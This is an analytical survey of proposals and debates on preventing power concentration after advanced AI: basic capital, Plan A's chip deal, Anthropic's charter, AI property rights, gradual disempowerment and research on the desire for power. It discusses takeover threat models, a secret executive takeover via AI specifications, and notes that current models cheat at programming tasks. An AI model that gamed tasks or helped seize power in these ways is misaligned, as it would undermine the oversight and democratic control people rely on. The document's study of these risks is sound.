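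Universal basic capital, which gives every citizen an ownership stake in productive assets, avoids concentrating ownership. But millions of small shareholders find it hard to act together, and a ruler who ignored the law could ignore their votes. The kill switch is meant to counter a ruler like that. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment fitted with a device that could redirect it, turn it off or destroy it. A strike by the owners of a fifth of the machines would be very effective, because turning them off might cut output by about a fifth.

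Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and offer it to show how far control could go. A faction or a foreign hacker might use the switches to wreck a power grid. The switches could also soon become irrelevant unless somebody made the robot factories keep installing them. If the stock of machines doubled twice a year and new machines had no switches, the share that citizens could turn off would fall from 100% to about 6% in two years.

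Trammell and Ho give several reasons for the government to invest on people's behalf rather than pay them a basic income they could use to buy shares themselves. People used to living on wages might save too little, and a large fund may be able to invest in private firms that small savers can't. Wide ownership might also protect people other than the owners. If the very rich could turn their wealth into swarms of drones, everybody would be safer if wealth were more evenly spread, much as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect the neighbours of gun owners from tyranny.

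Some versions of these ideas reached mainstream politics in 2026. *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to give every American an ownership interest in the gains from AI. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), the American politician Alex Bores wants direct payments to citizens if AI concentrates wealth, with some of the money going to independent oversight of AI. He compares the plan to fire insurance. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* argues for broad asset ownership, citing the tax-favoured retirement accounts that gave many American workers a stake in financial markets.

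All of these would help Americans. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend, which would also reach people in countries with no AI companies to tax. Governments would have to send money to foreigners who can't vote for them, so the dividend would have even less political protection than a national basic income.

Under a windfall commitment, a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. This could share wealth across borders without a treaty. The promise costs the company little today because it will probably never have to pay. OpenAI's retreat from its cap on investors' returns suggests that companies may not keep such promises later. A contract that let the beneficiaries sue would be better than a pledge, if courts could still enforce it.

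### Shares that people cannot sell

Giving everyone capital achieves little if most people soon sell it, as many Russians did in the 1990s. In 1992, the government began handing out vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares in state companies or sell for cash. Consumer prices rose more than twentyfold that year, and many people needed money immediately. People who lost their jobs to AI before they benefited from the boom would be under similar pressure to sell.

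In Plan A's epilogue, people may sell their claims to distant galaxies. One critic would ban these sales, along with loans secured on a claim and thousand-year leases, which amount to sales. The law already has similar restrictions. Americans can't sign over their Social Security benefits, and most countries ban organ sales.

A rule against selling would prevent people from trading a galaxy later for a house now, even if they preferred the house. It also wouldn't stop someone from taking the asset by force, or give scattered owners any more influence over the managers who run it. But it would stop the process that led to oligarchy in Russia through voluntary sales.

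The critic also suggests allocating resources in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years and leaving each more distant shell for a later decision. The first round would give away roughly 1% of what lies within 10,000 light-years, because our galaxy is a fairly flat disc, and a disc ten times as wide has a hundred times the area. If resources were spread evenly through space, the share would be only 0.1%, because a sphere ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume. Either way, a mistake in the first round would leave nearly everything still to be decided.

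Later rounds would have their own problems. If shares depended on population, people might copy themselves to claim more, so one proposal was to count all of a person's copies as one person. A group that did well in the first round might also be strong enough to rewrite the rules for the second. Staging helps most if early winners don't become rich enough to dominate later decisions.

### How Plan A would fit these pieces together

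Astral Codex Ten gives the most convenient account of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation for combining many of these measures. The plan's story assumes that America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they plausibly would. Its central event is a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development.

Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few factories can make them. They also trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres, which the AI Futures Project expects would find about 98.5% of them. The chips go into registered data centres that the other side can inspect. The remaining 1.5% could support a secret project, but the AI Futures Project calculates that such a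 project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains how the deal would also spread power. Each country regulates its own companies, so there is no global regulator to capture. Companies have to publish how they train their AI and what values they give it, but customers' conversations stay private. Slower progress and open research let other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity with something like a food ingredient label, and he expects no company to have enough of an advantage to manipulate elections. If the deal breaks down, the countries destroy the data centres built under it, so a renewed race would start roughly where the old one stopped.

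By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs, and a citizen's dividend supports the rest. The participating countries limit growth to one doubling a year by requiring permits for computing power, and most of the American permit fees go to the public. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that the plan pays each American adult $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. Scott Alexander's version of the dividend starts lower but grows 64-fold in two years, while the economy could at most quadruple in that time, so a payment tied to computing power couldn't keep growing faster than the rest of the economy for long.

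In Trammell and Ho's ranking, the dividend counts as a basic income, which gives people little control over capital. The plan relies on AI to prevent capture instead. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AI is fully aligned, governments give it control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons. Elected or unelected leaders still make policy, but if one attempts a coup, the AI that controls the missiles refuses to cooperate.

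This would stop a leader who needed those weapons. It is less clear what the AI should do about a leader who rigs the courts and the electoral commission through a series of valid decisions, since those decisions are in the layer left to humans. If the AI stepped in, it would be deciding what counts as democracy. Until the handover, governments would have only each other's inspectors to restrain the people running them.

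One critic of AI Futures Project's plan says it explains in detail how each country could watch and threaten the other but offers no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe. The two presidents bargain and shout at each other until China gives in. The critic thinks no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether a training run was dangerous. A country that depended less on AI chips might also gain by triggering their destruction.

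The critic also worries about surveillance, because the plan lets governments inspect most of what AI systems process at a time when nearly all business and politics depends on AI. Its promise of strict privacy covers at most 100,000 top-end chips' worth of computing out of an eventual 100 billion, or one part in a million. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to people who called the plan's chip controls a "global panopticon", and compares them to technologists who see world dictatorship in what Washington considers an obvious regulatory framework. That is a fair answer to worries about tracking where chips are, but inspecting what people do with them gives governments much more power.

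One of the plan's creators answered that it would still work with far more private computing. He argued that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, because more companies in more countries would have advanced AI and the public could see how they trained it. Another reader raised the harder problem of why the two governments would choose a plan that spreads power when there is always a similar plan that gives more of it to the people in charge. China and America might each insist on protection against the other without insisting on protection for anyone else.

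The general argument for optimism has the same gap. Powerful people have good reason to stop one rival from taking everything, but much less reason to stop a small club that includes them. The public would have to insist on stopping such a club, and Plan A relies on trustworthy AI forecasters to show voters and politicians what would happen otherwise. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

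### What laws and company charters constrained in 2026

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in writing limits on power into its charter. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, after a filing that set out who would control it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The co-founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders together.

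The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement insulates the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, directly, but it could replace the directors who make up that majority until the board was willing to dismiss him.

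This structure does divide power, since investors can't force the company to release a dangerous product and no single founder can control the board. An earlier version gave investors more power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them had a power of termination. But the structure mainly protects Anthropic's leaders from outsiders. It would do little to stop one of those leaders from planting a hidden loyalty, because directors can't vote against something they don't know about. The public also doesn't elect the trustees or the founders.

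The founders have also promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That could spread a great deal of wealth without spreading any control, because the special share carries votes but no claim on profits.

The structure will eventually have to work without the people who designed it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover of the board harder. Staggered terms would also slow a public-spirited reformer as much as a hostile buyer.

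The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested a different protection, contracts between AI companies and governments. Forethought considered these especially promising, partly because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. Anthropic kept its terms, but its executives said the supply-chain designation that followed could cost the company billions of dollars, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

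For AI that refuses orders, the reasoning of the appeals court in Washington matters more than the result. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Because the company could enforce its contract through training, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system would "fail to engage". An AI trained to refuse to join a coup would have the same kind of restriction. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety limits.

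The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a company that won't make AI that obeys every order, but it doesn't require any company to make such AI. A government that can choose among suppliers needs only one that is willing. In the parallel case, a federal judge in California found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. That right protects a company from retaliation for its opinions, but doesn't necessarily protect its terms of sale. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing in Washington that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor.

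State laws also put pressure on the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise certain concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. These laws make some secrets harder to keep, but lawmakers wrote them with accidents and weapons in mind. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The AI must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a chief executive directed obedient AI to take over a government, the takeover might not meet that definition, because the AI would be under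 human oversight the whole time.

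## The case that something other than human ambition will decide

Coups, charity and shareholder votes matter only if people keep control of AI, or at least of the economy it runs. Some writers expect people to lose control of both, while others expect AI to change society too slowly for anyone to capture it in a few years. If either group is right, human ambition may not be the main thing to worry about.

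### A superintelligence with no use for title deeds

The 2026 LessWrong essay *On Owning Galaxies* argues against the belief that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies. It says that property lasts only as long as someone with enough force protects it. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish were stronger and took their gold. A superintelligence would be stronger than any court or army, so an ownership record in a government database would restrain it only if it wanted to be restrained.

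If the AI's aims conflicted with people's, it would have little reason to hand the universe to owners who might later replace it. Even if it obeyed the letter of the law, it could talk people into signing everything away. If it cared about people, it would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived. In both cases, someone who had spent years accumulating shares would have gained nothing lasting.

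An AI that took everything for itself would end the problem of human power-seeking, but the singularity would no longer be benign. A value-aligned AI could actually solve the problem, because a would-be ruler would have nobody to carry out his orders. But someone has to decide to build that kind of AI. One reader of a related essay pointed out that an AI with ordinary moral intuitions would refuse to create a society where a few people owned everything, while an obedient AI would object only if its user did. He suspected that most billionaires would rather develop the obedient kind. If so, human ambition could decide the outcome before superintelligence exists.

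Scott Alexander, one of the writers the essay mentions, replied in the comments that it had overlooked a third possibility, that AI might follow its developer's specification in the spirit the company intended. He expects the specification to tell the AI to serve its users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, much as one might instruct a good remote worker. He doubts developers will have time to change their approach between AI that can do a remote worker's job and superintelligence. The new social order would then develop from the existing one, and money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge would already be rich. He offered this as one scenario among many.

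Another reader objected that current models cheat at programming tasks, so they can't have fully absorbed their specifications. The essay's author added that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots. OpenAI's specification instructs its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, which is a problem if people are counting on AI to uphold their property rights.

Another objection was that the head of a company could train its AI to follow the company's most recently published specification, then publish a new one at the right moment. Each step would look harmless. Alexander thinks a secret takeover would be much harder than this suggests, because the executive would need a compliant and extremely competent alignment team to work for months without anybody telling the government.

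Alexander's reply makes it plausible that today's property claims could survive. But they would survive because the people who now run companies and governments were still in charge. On his account, human power-seeking remains a problem, because those people could still fight over who gets to rewrite the AI's instructions.

### Whether AIs would protect property for their own sake

If there were many AIs, they might want property rights as protection from one another. Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs that owned property would have a reason to leave everyone else's alone. He compares people to Alaskans, who own roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that people elsewhere would stop trusting that their own property was safe,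 and the economy would collapse. Likewise, if AIs robbed people, each AI would have to worry about being robbed next, even if people no longer did any useful work.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue for a similar proposal. They argue that today's law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, they would have something to lose from a war. Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour, whereas his own argument doesn't need this assumption.

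*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite. AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. People couldn't safely join such a deal because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The humans living there would predictably take over, even though it is hard to say exactly how.

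Whether AIs could rob people without coming to fear one another depends largely on how clear the line between people and AIs is. If 49 US states robbed Alaska, 48 could rob the next one, so no state would feel safe. But people don't distrust a farmer because of how he treats his hens, since the line between people and hens is clear. Assadi hopes that AIs will join organisations alongside people gradually, so that no obvious line forms. He accepts that his argument fails if one AI dominates or if AIs coordinate almost perfectly, and he thinks the danger grows if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly.

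He puts the chance of an explosion in AI abilities driven by better software alone at only 5–10%. Anyone who assumes a technological singularity should probably think a sudden change is more likely than he does, and so rely less on his argument. Even if he is right, AIs that upheld all existing property rights would protect an oligarch's fortune along with everyone else's savings.

### How landowners lost an economy they owned

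People might also keep their property and still lose control. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held almost all the capital in most societies and controlled politics too. They seemed well placed to own the factories, mines and railways that came next. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had little or no importance, often without violence. One blogger thinks this could happen to people in general, even if they own everything when the singularity begins and the law continues to protect them.

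The landowners had the wrong kind of capital, and most of the growth went to new firms they couldn't easily invest in. They had also lost a bargaining advantage. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge the tenant nearly all the surplus as rent. He knew much less about what a factory would earn, so the industrialist kept more of the profit. Investors today have a similar problem, because managers know far more about the business than investors do. The problem would get much worse if the managers were AIs that thought faster than any shareholder.

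Even small losses of this kind add up quickly in a growing economy. Suppose the original owners lose a fraction *ℓ* of their share each time the economy doubles. After *n* doublings, their share is

(1 − *ℓ*)<sup>*n*</sup>

and their wealth has grown by a factor of

(2 × (1 − *ℓ*))<sup>*n*</sup>

If *ℓ* is 20%, then after ten doublings, people who once owned everything would own about 11% of the economy and be 110 times richer. At two doublings a year, that would take five years. The blogger expects the transition to take decades or even centuries, and thinks people might live extremely well throughout it. A minor rich person today is probably better off than a powerful medieval lord, but has much less power.

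Trammell and Patel predict nearly the opposite, that those who are rich when wages disappear will stay ahead. The two views differ mainly on whether established owners can buy into whatever grows fastest. Landowners often couldn't, because they lacked the rare skills that industrialists had. If AI made those skills available to anyone who could pay, as Drago and Laine expect, established owners would do better than the landowners did.

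The comparison is also weak as an argument that human ambition won't matter, because the people who displaced the landowners were ambitious humans. AIs can't own property under today's law, so whatever shareholders lost would at first go to the founders, managers and officials who controlled the AI. The blogger sees little economic reason to build independent AIs instead of obedient ones, and wants to stop AIs from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves without people. Assadi's proposal would give them some of that independence. If AIs don't have it, the feudal example suggests that one human elite would replace another.

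### Drift that nobody orders

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control in which machines become better or cheaper than people at almost everything that keeps society running, including management, art and companionship. Firms that wait for human managers fall behind, and AI comes to produce more of the culture that shapes what people want. A government staffed by AI can work efficiently without citizens taking part. These changes reinforce one another. A person without a job has less influence over the government, for example, and may not see the problem if AI writes most of the news.

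Obedient AI wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because each system could serve its own operator faithfully while competition among the operators produced an outcome none of them wanted. One defender of the argument imagines an AI telling its owner that it can build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner who was losing to rivals might accept. If he accepted ten such offers and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%.

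People may start to lose influence while they still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper about how people use AI assistants in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AIs. Such a team may beat a purely human one if it is faster, even if its work reflects human values less well, and a person would still sign off on every decision.

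Estimates of the danger differ widely. One computer scientist who makes this argument puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that these scenarios are a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do.

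The same critic asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerged. Another reader expects people to have honest AI advisers who would tell them if an organisation had stopped serving its purpose, so that they could vote or go to court. A defender replies that such an adviser might confirm that people were losing control and that the government needed massive reform, but then say it couldn't help them destabilise the government because that would be illegal. Requiring AI to follow the law might prevent coups, as some hope, but it could also make it harder to remove a government that no longer needed its citizens.

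Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the drift towards catastrophe would probably meet much more resistance than Kulveit and colleagues imagine. He complains that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the drift. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank can then fail. In the same way, the belief that superintelligence is coming could set off a political upheaval before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

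His criticism makes a smooth decline less likely, but an upheaval would give ambitious people new opportunities. A movement against AI would need leaders, and a government could use the unrest to justify emergency powers. Even a quiet drift would help such people for a while, because citizens would have less leverage to stop them. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that rulers are at risk too, since a dictator who refused to hand decisions to AI could lose to one who agreed. Making everyone less ambitious would not help much either, because a company that wanted only to survive would face the same pressure to replace its managers with AI.

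### Change at the speed of institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change how they work much more slowly. AI might speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster way to test new drugs.

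Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take such bottlenecks seriously. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing down AI itself as the main way to stay safe. Other people notice the bottlenecks but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. Two of them had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even something as transformative as electricity counts as "normal" technology, and that people shouldn't picture AI as a separate species.

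They also question the feedback loop that most accounts of a singularity rely on. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a widening gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and the results could eventually weaken their argument.

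If they are right, a would-be ruler couldn't replace a country's officials and soldiers with machines in a year or two, and his opponents would have more time to notice what he was doing. If the century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within ten years took forty years, Americans could hold ten presidential elections in that time instead of two or three. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for one group to keep the best AI to itself.

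That would delay the danger without removing it. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but say these institutions need serious reform. Extra time helps only if people use it to make those reforms. The bottlenecks may also hold back law-abiding organisations more than a usurper. A hospital has to wait for a regulator's approval, but a leader planning a coup would ignore any rule he could. Slow change would offer even less protection against an elected leader who takes over the courts and the electoral commission one appointment at a time, because he could do this without AI.

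## Whether the desire for wealth, rank and control runs out

Slow change would give people more time to stop an ambitious leader, but they might not need to if abundance made him lose interest in power. That would depend on why he wanted it. People seek wealth and power for at least four reasons: comfort, security, rank and control over others.

Abundance can satisfy the desire for comfort, because a person can eat only so much and use only so many rooms. It can't by itself provide security, because people who no longer fear hunger can still fear that a stronger neighbour will take what they have. Rank and control over other people stay scarce no matter how much an economy produces.

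Observers have trouble telling these motives apart. A billionaire who starts another company might enjoy the work, fear losing his fortune, want to overtake a rival or like giving orders, and even he may not know which it is.

### Hobbes, Keynes and Hirsch

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He argued that even someone content with a moderate amount of power needs more to be sure of keeping what he has, because other people might take it.

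If Hobbes is right, people should stop seeking wealth, rank and control once they are safe. Wealth alone wouldn't make them safe, since a rich person with weak defenses is a more tempting target than a poor one. They would need either a position that nobody could challenge or, as Hobbes proposed, an authority strong enough to protect everyone. Seth Herd's hopes for a secure ruler depend on the unchallengeable position, but only one person or group can hold it, and everyone else then has more reason to be afraid.

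Hobbes said only that greed is not always the cause of people's pursuit of power, so some people may simply want more. In the same passage, he says that kings who have secured their power with laws at home and wars abroad develop a new desire. Some want fame from a new conquest, but others want ease and sensual pleasure, or admiration for their skill at some art.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes separated absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. He expected rich countries to meet everyone's absolute needs within about a century, but thought relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living.

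A little arithmetic shows why growth can't satisfy them. Suppose a man's satisfaction with his standing depends on his income *x* divided by the average income *a*. If growth multiplies everybody's income by *F*, his standing becomes

(*F* × *x*) / (*F* × *a*) = *x* / *a*

which is what it was before.

The economist Fred Hirsch developed this idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional goods". Besides rank, the term covers goods whose supply is limited, such as top jobs or cottages with an unspoilt view, and goods that get worse as more people have them. A degree, for example, helps less in getting a job once every applicant has one. As other goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income competing for positional ones. If incomes rise a hundredfold and the number of cottages stays the same, people will bid the price up roughly a hundredfold, and mostly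 the same people will live in them.

Technology might relieve some of this scarcity. An artificial island or a very good simulation might satisfy someone who just enjoys looking at the sea, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to be one of the few with a sea view, because that pleasure depends on other people going without.

Hirsch's account implies that security won't stop people of that kind from seeking more, because a man can be perfectly safe and still be in second place. The two accounts therefore differ about a ruler who has no rivals left to fear. Hobbes's main argument implies that he can stop, although some of the kings Hobbes describes don't. Hirsch's implies that he will keep guarding his lead, because he would lose what he values if others caught up, even if they never threatened him.

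In *Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell argued that once people were sure of moderate comfort, they would pursue power rather than wealth. If he was right, abundance might shift people's ambition toward power without reducing it.

### How much money people want

Economics textbooks often state that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno tested this in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022) by asking 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make someone the richest person in the world at the time. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Depending on the country, 8% to 39% of people wanted as much as they could get.

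That minority tended to be younger people who lived in cities and valued power, success and independence. Some may have wanted unlimited money for the power it brings. Others may have meant to give it away, since $100 billion could pay for many hospitals.

The result is encouraging evidence that the desire for comfort runs out, but weaker evidence about the desire for rank. Someone with $10 million today is far richer than nearly everybody he knows, so people who chose that amount may have wanted a comfortable life, a high position or both. Nobody asked the participants whether $10 million would still be enough if all their neighbours had $10 billion.

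After the survey came out, some economists pointed to contrary findings by their colleague Richard Easterlin. He had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted, such as a second car, a holiday home or foreign travel. He concluded that as people's incomes rose, they kept wanting about two more goods than they had. Bain says in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that Easterlin's analyses relied on selected parts of the data, and that some used education instead of income even though the surveys had recorded income.

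Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed data from the full set of 11,865 people. About a third had no unfulfilled wants on a list of ten goods, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Because the list can't cover everything a person might desire, Bain and Bongiorno also looked at broader questions. Only about half the respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. Bain adds that this desire became more common between the 1970s and the 1990s, and he links the change to cuts in public services that left people to rely on themselves. That would fit Hobbes's view that insecurity drives people to pursue more, but much else changed in America over those years.

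People can also want fewer goods and still want more wealth. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology found that better-off people were more likely to define themselves by what they had, and that this drove them to seek more. Such a person may have every item on Easterlin's list and still want more money.

Inequality seems to make such desires stronger. *Economic inequality fuels desire for wealth and status, reveals global study* (Lubag, 2024) describes research that found this effect in every social class. Poorer people mainly wanted to improve their lives, while richer people were more concerned with how they compared with others. This research suggests that if wages disappear and ownership becomes as concentrated as Trammell and Patel expect, many people will want wealth and status more than they do now, even if they are much richer.

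### Wanting to be above other people

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the first world, where they would have half the purchasing power but earn more than everyone else.

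Respondents cared most about relative standing for things like attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays. Most would rather have four weeks off than two, even if everybody else got eight. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the exercise in France and got mostly similar results. Research in poorer countries has produced more mixed evidence on whether other people's incomes make someone less satisfied. The survey choices were also hypothetical, and someone who ticks a box for the lower salary might feel differently about a real pay cut.

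*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that it is. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others. One survey it cites, of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, found that feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative emotions better than the satisfaction of any other need measured. In a laboratory experiment, 88% of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank in their group. In real groups, such as workplaces and sports teams, 55% wanted to be at or near the top. Some people asked for a lower rank, but follow-up experiments suggested they did so because they thought the group expected it.

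A society could in principle give everybody respect, but people may also want to rank above others. *Striving for superiority* describes an experiment in which 226 people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did. Reaching the top may not satisfy this desire either. *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps, 2020) reports that having high status makes people want status more.

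Frank (2005) offers an evolutionary explanation. Even in the worst famines of early human history there was some food, and it went to whoever had the most resources, so people who cared about their relative position were more likely to survive. Abundance would remove the famines, but the desire could easily outlast its original purpose, as our taste for sugar has.

People can want status without wanting to rule others. Anderson and colleagues distinguish status, which others give willingly, from power, which lets someone force others to obey. People usually give status to those who seem skilled and willing to help. Chiefs on the Pacific Northwest coast of America competed for prestige by giving away their possessions, and people in experiments give more when others can see them. A very rich person who wanted admiration might be generous for the same reason.

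Abundance could weaken this incentive, though. A chief who gave away blankets impressed people because blankets were valuable. If anyone could have as many blankets as he liked, the chief would need something else to give, and most of what stays scarce, such as land and authority, is much harder to give up. People might also need one another's skills less if AI were better at nearly everything. They could still admire those skills, since chess players still have fans decades after computers overtook them.

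### Wanting control for its own sake

The desire for power for its own sake matters most for capture, and it is the hardest motive to measure because power nearly always brings other benefits. A minister can decide what happens to people, but also gets a salary, a car and some protection. Economists have therefore designed games in which power brings no other benefit.

Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, put people in pairs and gave each person $12.30. One of them could pay up to $2 for the right to set the other's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Later, the same person chose only between the outcome he had paid for and the original equal split. Someone who had paid because he liked the outcome should choose it again. But about 28% of participants had paid for the right to decide and then wouldn't pay anything for the result they had picked, so they seem to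 have wanted the power to decide.

These people gave up over a tenth of what they could have earned. They set their partners' earnings at almost every level in the range, while those who cared about the outcome nearly always gave the maximum. Hardly anyone paid just for power when the partner was a charity, or when paying only made a computer pick the other person's earnings at random. They apparently wanted to choose personally what happened to another person.

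Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, ran a larger test with 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. For 1,514 of them, they found two ways of dividing money between strangers that the participant considered equally good. They then asked how much each of these people would pay to choose between the two personally instead of leaving the choice to someone else. A person who doesn't care which option is chosen has no practical reason to pay, yet 41.4% did. Another 39.8% would pay neither to choose nor to avoid choosing, and 18.8% paid to avoid it. Those who wanted the power gave up an average of 8.2% of their money for it. People with a stronger desire for power also put less weight on equality and were more supportive of rule by a strong leader or the army.

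In an experiment reported in *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), 193 Arizona students could spend up to $2 on raising or lowering a partner's earnings, at prices that differed each round. Gidseg classed 28% as benevolent because they sometimes raised their partner's earnings and never lowered them. Another 37% did both at different times, 10% only lowered them and were labeled "malevolent", and 24% bought power once or not at all. Many students paid just as much to control points that were worth nothing. The label "malevolent" may be too harsh, since students who had just paid for power were poorer than their partners and might have wanted to make their earnings more equal.

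The psychologist Joris Lammers and his co-authors came to a more reassuring conclusion in 2016, after nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. They distinguished power as influence over others from power as autonomy, or freedom from other people's influence. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, but experiencing it as influence didn't predict a desire for power. Gaining autonomy satisfied the desire, while gaining influence did not. Earlier research by M. Ena Inesi and colleagues similarly found that people with plenty of choice in their own lives strive less for power, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*.

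This is good news if it holds under post-scarcity, because a citizen with a large, secure income and no boss would have far more autonomy than most people have now. It is less good for anyone living under a ruler who could take the income away. Rulers may not gain autonomy either. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined new data from 298 people with existing data from 498 and unexpectedly found that high influence was not associated with high autonomy. Someone who seeks power in order to be free could therefore keep acquiring influence for years without becoming freer.

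The two sets of results concern different questions. Lammers and his co-authors studied what generally makes people want more or less power. The economists removed autonomy from their game and still found a large minority who paid to decide for others. Despite the apparent contradiction, both could be right if freedom is enough for most people but some would still want control.

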